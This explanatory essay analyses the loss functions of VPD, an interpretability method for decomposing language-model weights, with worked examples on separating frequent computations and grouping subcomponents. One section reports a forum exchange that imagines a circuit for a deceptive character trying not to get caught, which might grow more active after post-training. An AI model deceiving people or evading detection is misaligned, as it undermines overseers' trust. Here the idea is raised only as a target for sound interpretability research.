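The 150-part explanation of "her" includes a key subcomponent that is important on almost every token. VPD's training discourages such subcomponents because it penalises importance separately at every position. A subcomponent that is important at 1,000 positions adds at least 1,000 times as much to the penalty as one that is important at only one. Computations that run on almost every token might therefore be harder to find than rare ones, or harder to separate from each other.

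### Two penalties on importance

Bushnaq and colleagues define the importance minimality loss as

L_min = (1/N) Σ g(t, c)^p,

where the sum runs over all N positions t in a batch and all subcomponents c. A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens, so N is 32,768. If every importance is 0 or 1, the loss is simply the average number of important subcomponents per position.

This loss can't break up a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs. Suppose one computation sends the first input number to the first output, and another sends the second input number to the same place:

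```
[ 1  1  0 ]     [ 1  0  0 ]     [ 0  1  0 ]
[ 0  0  0 ]  =  [ 0  0  0 ]  +  [ 0  0  0 ]
```

All three matrices have rank one, so a decomposition can keep the left-hand matrix as a single subcomponent. If the model needs each computation at 1 per cent of positions, and never both at the same position, the single subcomponent is important at 2 per cent of positions. Two separate subcomponents are important at 1 per cent each, so the loss is 0.02 either way. If the model sometimes needs both computations at the same position, the single subcomponent gives a lower loss.

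Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the inner activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They also describe a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, so each group adds up to a single rank-one matrix, and splitting that matrix would not lower the minimality loss.

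They therefore added a frequency loss:

L_freq = (1/N) Σ g(t, c)^p × log₂(1 + s_c).

Here s_c is the sum of g(t, c)^p over the batch, which is roughly the number of positions where subcomponent c is important. Each use of a subcomponent adds more to the frequency loss if that subcomponent is also important at many other positions. Doubling s_c adds about 1 to the logarithm, so one subcomponent that is important at half the positions adds more to the loss than two that are important at a quarter each, combined. In the example above, the frequency loss is 0.187 for the single subcomponent and 0.167 for the separate ones.

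The researchers chose the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also offer an argument for it. A computer stores weights with limited precision, and a rounding error does a little damage at each position where the subcomponent is important. A subcomponent that is important at more positions therefore needs more precise weights to keep the total damage below a fixed limit. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, for example, a subcomponent that is important four times as often needs one more bit of precision.

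In the published run, the minimality loss has a weight of 0.0002 and the frequency loss has a weight of 0.0001. The table shows their sum for each position where a subcomponent has an importance of 1.

| How often the subcomponent is important | Positions in a batch | Penalty per use | Penalty after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per batch | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0003 |
| 1% of positions | 328 | 5.2 | 0.0010 |
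| 10% of positions | 3,277 | 6.8 | 0.0014 |
| 50% of positions | 16,384 | 8.0 | 0.0016 |
| Every position | 32,768 | 8.5 | 0.0017 |

Marking a subcomponent as important lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the weighted penalty. A subcomponent that is always important therefore has to reduce the error about 1.6 times as much per use as one that is important at 1 per cent of positions. This difference is small enough that the penalty won't remove a computation that clearly matters, though it could remove one that helps very slightly at every token.

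The weight of the frequency loss needs some tuning. If it is too low, training tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles. Raising it also makes the decomposition sparser overall, so the minimality loss may need a lower weight.

### How many subcomponents each position needs

The four layers contribute very unequally to the 205 subcomponents that an average position needs.

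| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Important at an average position | Share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| Second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| Third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend comparing such counts with the rank of the weight matrices, because any matrix of rank 768 is a sum of 768 rank-one parts that could all stay on. A count of 205 across 24 matrices averages fewer than nine per matrix, so the decomposition is a large simplification. The true count may be higher, since the damage under adversarial masks suggests that some importances are too low.

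The averages hide big differences between subcomponents. In the second layer, q:316 and k:329 are important at nearly every position, so together they account for almost 2 of the 18.9. The other 846 subcomponents are important at about 2 per cent of positions on average. So the penalties don't prevent VPD from finding a subcomponent that is nearly always important.

### When training can separate two computations

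Finding two such subcomponents in the same matrix is harder, because there are many ways to divide a matrix into rank-one parts. Suppose computation A copies the first number of a vector and computation B copies the second. The true division is the first line below, but the second line adds up to the same matrix:

```
[ 1  0 ]     [ 1     0    ]     [ 0     0    ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0     0    ]  +  [ 0     1    ]

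[ 1  0 ]     [ 0.36  0.48 ]     [  0.64 -0.48 ]
[ 0  1 ]  =  [ 0.48  0.64 ]  +  [ -0.48  0.36 ]
```

On the input (1, 0), only A is needed. With the true division, A's subcomponent outputs (1, 0) and B's outputs (0, 0), so B's can have an importance of 0. The mixed pair outputs (0.36, 0.48) and (0.64, −0.48), so both are needed to produce (1, 0).

The calculation below assumes that a mixed pair is always like this, so the model needs both members in full whenever it needs either computation. If it needs A and B independently, each at half the positions, two separate subcomponents contribute 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 per position to the minimality loss. The model needs at least one of the computations at 75 per cent of positions, so the mixed pair contributes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The table repeats this calculation for other frequencies and adds the frequency loss at its published weight.

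| How often the model needs each computation | Minimality loss, separate | Minimality loss, mixed | Both losses, separate | Both losses, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of positions | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 50% of positions | 1.00 | 1.50 | 8.00 | 12.44 |
| 90% of positions | 1.80 | 1.98 | 15.16 | 16.82 |
| Every position | 2.00 | 2.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 |

At 90 per cent, the true division still has the lower loss. The frequency loss widens the gap from 0.18 to about 1.65, which is small compared with the two losses' total of 1,102 for the whole model at the end of training. At 100 per cent, no loss favours the true division. The other losses don't distinguish the two divisions, because every mask is 1 at every position and the outputs are exactly the same.

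Under the minimality loss, the gap equals the share of positions where the model needs exactly one of the two computations. Frequency matters only because it limits that share. Two rare computations that always occur together are as inseparable as two that run all the time, though it is less clear that the rare pair should count as two computations.

The assumption about mixed pairs exaggerates the gap when the mixing is slight. If one subcomponent contains all of A and only a trace of B, removing the trace may barely change the model's output, and the pair is then penalized only slightly more than the true division. Training may therefore stop at a nearly correct division, especially for frequent computations, where the gap is already small.

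Two computations that share a read or write direction are a harder case, because they can merge into a single subcomponent. The frequency loss was meant to split them, and it does when they are rarely needed at the same position. But if the model needs each at half the positions, independently of the other, the penalty is 6.2 for one merged subcomponent and 8.0 for two separate ones. With the published weights and batch size, merging gives the lower penalty once the model needs each computation at more than about one position in eight. The second layer's q:316, which serves two attention behaviours through one read direction, may be an example.

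### Are the circuits most worth finding active on many tokens?

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced the VPD paper on the online forum LessWrong in May 2026, a commenter asked whether the method depends on each component affecting only a small subset of tokens, and whether that was a problem. The commenter guessed that the most important circuits to interpret are useful on many tokens.

The reader's examples were circuits for a deceptive character trying not to get caught, and for reasoning about how to steer a story towards a happy ending. During pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, such circuits might be active on about one token in 10,000. If they began to produce real deception, they would be active much more often in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. The reader saw no clear way to avoid this problem, because transformers don't seem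 very sparse. But small transformers might have sparse explanations, since the world they model probably does.

One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find subcomponents that are important at many positions, such as q:316 and k:329. The method would have trouble if one layer had many circuits that were all in use at every position of every text, but the author said the problem is much more manageable when that isn't the case. The author didn't know whether VPD could currently separate two very frequent circuits under realistic conditions. In theory it should, because unless the model always uses them at the same positions, separating them would lower the training loss.

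The calculation for mixed pairs supports the author's theoretical point, although the case of a shared direction is an exception. The example of q:316 and k:329 is weaker support. The two subcomponents are in different matrices, query and key, so training never had to separate them. The example shows that VPD can find one nearly constant subcomponent in a matrix, which nobody in the exchange disputed.

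Judging by the reader's numbers, the two stages of training also seem to pose different problems. A circuit that is active on one token in 10,000 would be needed about three times per batch and more than a million times over VPD's training run, which is plenty of data. The same circuit might be hard to isolate in a post-trained model if the decomposition used only conversations in which the circuit is always active. Adding texts on which it is inactive should help, because the gap depends on positions where the model needs one computation and not the other.

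Bushnaq and colleagues suggest another option, which is to decompose only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. This would leave out computations the model already had, including those that run on every token. It would help less if fine-tuning mainly made an existing circuit more active, because the change in weights might be small and spread over whatever triggers the circuit.

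The purpose of a constant subcomponent may be hard to work out even after VPD finds it. Researchers usually start by looking for what the texts on which a subcomponent is important have in common, but this reveals very little if it is important on every text. For q:316, the useful evidence came from its interactions with keys and from ablating it. Studying a circuit for deception would require similar experiments, and researchers would have to know which behaviour to measure.

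### When one computation is spread over several positions

A mechanism can involve several subcomponents, so VPD has an optional last step that groups them into larger components. It treats a subcomponent as important if its importance is above 0.01, and a group as important wherever any of its members is. It then looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ s_i × (log₂ k + α r_i).

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of positions where group i is important, and r_i is the number of subcomponents in that group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k. The term with α is a penalty for inspecting every subcomponent in the group, and the researcher chooses α.

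With 10,000 groups, naming one takes about 13.3 bits. If two subcomponents are always important together, grouping them saves 13.3 bits at each position where they are important, because one name is enough. If they are never important together, grouping them saves almost nothing and adds α each time one of them is important, because the other is irrelevant there. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs until only one group is left, usually choosing among the few merges that give the lowest total number of bits. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped reducing that total.

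The calculation counts two subcomponents as occurring together only if they are important at the same position. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore misses circuits that span several positions, such as the induction head. In "A B … A", the query acts at the second "A" and the key at "B". The two always work together, but they may never be important at the same position, so the algorithm would have no basis for grouping them.

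In Christensen and Smith's induction model, this rule would probably divide one mechanism into three groups, one for each position where its parts act. It would group the first layer's query subcomponent with the second layer's key and value subcomponents, because all of them are important at the answer token. It would separate that query subcomponent from the first layer's key subcomponent, even though the two produce the attention score together.

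Frequent computations cause the opposite error. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, Bushnaq and colleagues derive the condition under which grouping lowers the cost:

α < q/(1 − q) × (log₂ k)/2,

where q is the probability that one is important at a position where the other is. Two unrelated subcomponents that are independently important at 90 per cent of positions have q = 0.9. So do two rare subcomponents that nearly always occur together because they belong to the same mechanism. With 10,000 groups, both pairs would merge at any α below about 60. Subcomponents that are important everywhere have q = 1 and would merge at any α, even if they are in different layers and have nothing to do with each other.

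Counting two subcomponents as occurring together whenever both are important anywhere in the same text would make the second error much worse. Even fairly rare subcomponents are important somewhere in almost every long text, so unrelated pairs would often seem to belong together. A better count might include only pairs of positions with strong attention between them, and compare the result with what would be expected by chance.

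None of this affects the individual importances, because VPD groups the subcomponents only after training. Bushnaq and colleagues found most subcomponents interpretable without grouping and rarely used the groups in their analyses. They also didn't tune α carefully. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants a list of whole mechanisms, for example to find every part involved in a behaviour they plan to remove.

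### A graded cut-off

Counts such as 205 per position depend on how strictly training separates important subcomponents from unimportant ones, which is determined by the weights of the losses. Bushnaq and colleagues have proposed a graded function that would predict how much accuracy is lost by leaving out each subcomponent, without fixing a cutoff in advance.

Suppose three subcomponents are active at some position, and leaving out each one on its own would raise the output error by 0.5, 0.02 and 0.0005 respectively. A function with one fixed cut-off might mark the first two as important and the third as unimportant. A graded function would keep the differences, and researchers could choose a cut-off afterwards. The explanation would contain one subcomponent at a cut-off of 0.1, two at 0.01 and all three at 0.0001. Researchers could then plot the number of subcomponents per position against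 the cut-off instead of reporting a single figure.

We would learn more from such a function about subcomponents that are important on almost every token. At present, k:329 can have an importance of 1 both on tokens where removing it would ruin the prediction and on tokens where removing it would barely change the prediction. Fractional importances already show some differences in degree, but Bushnaq and colleagues didn't train them for this purpose.

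A graded scale gives each subcomponent one number, so every short explanation has to be contained in the longer ones. This is a problem because the best explanation with 50 parts may not be a subset of the best one with 100. For example, when two subcomponents back each other up, the function would have to rank one below the other to determine which is left out first.

The proposal could also help to separate frequent computations, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't make this argument. Suppose the model uses A and B at every position, but each makes a large difference at only half of them, independently of the other. With a strict cut-off, both count everywhere, so the true division and a mixed pair each have a count of 2 per position. With a looser cut-off, each computation counts only where it makes a large difference, so the average count is again 1.0 for the true division and 1.5 for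 the mixed pair. Training over a range of cut-offs would therefore favour the true division. If A and B mattered equally at every position, it would still favour neither.
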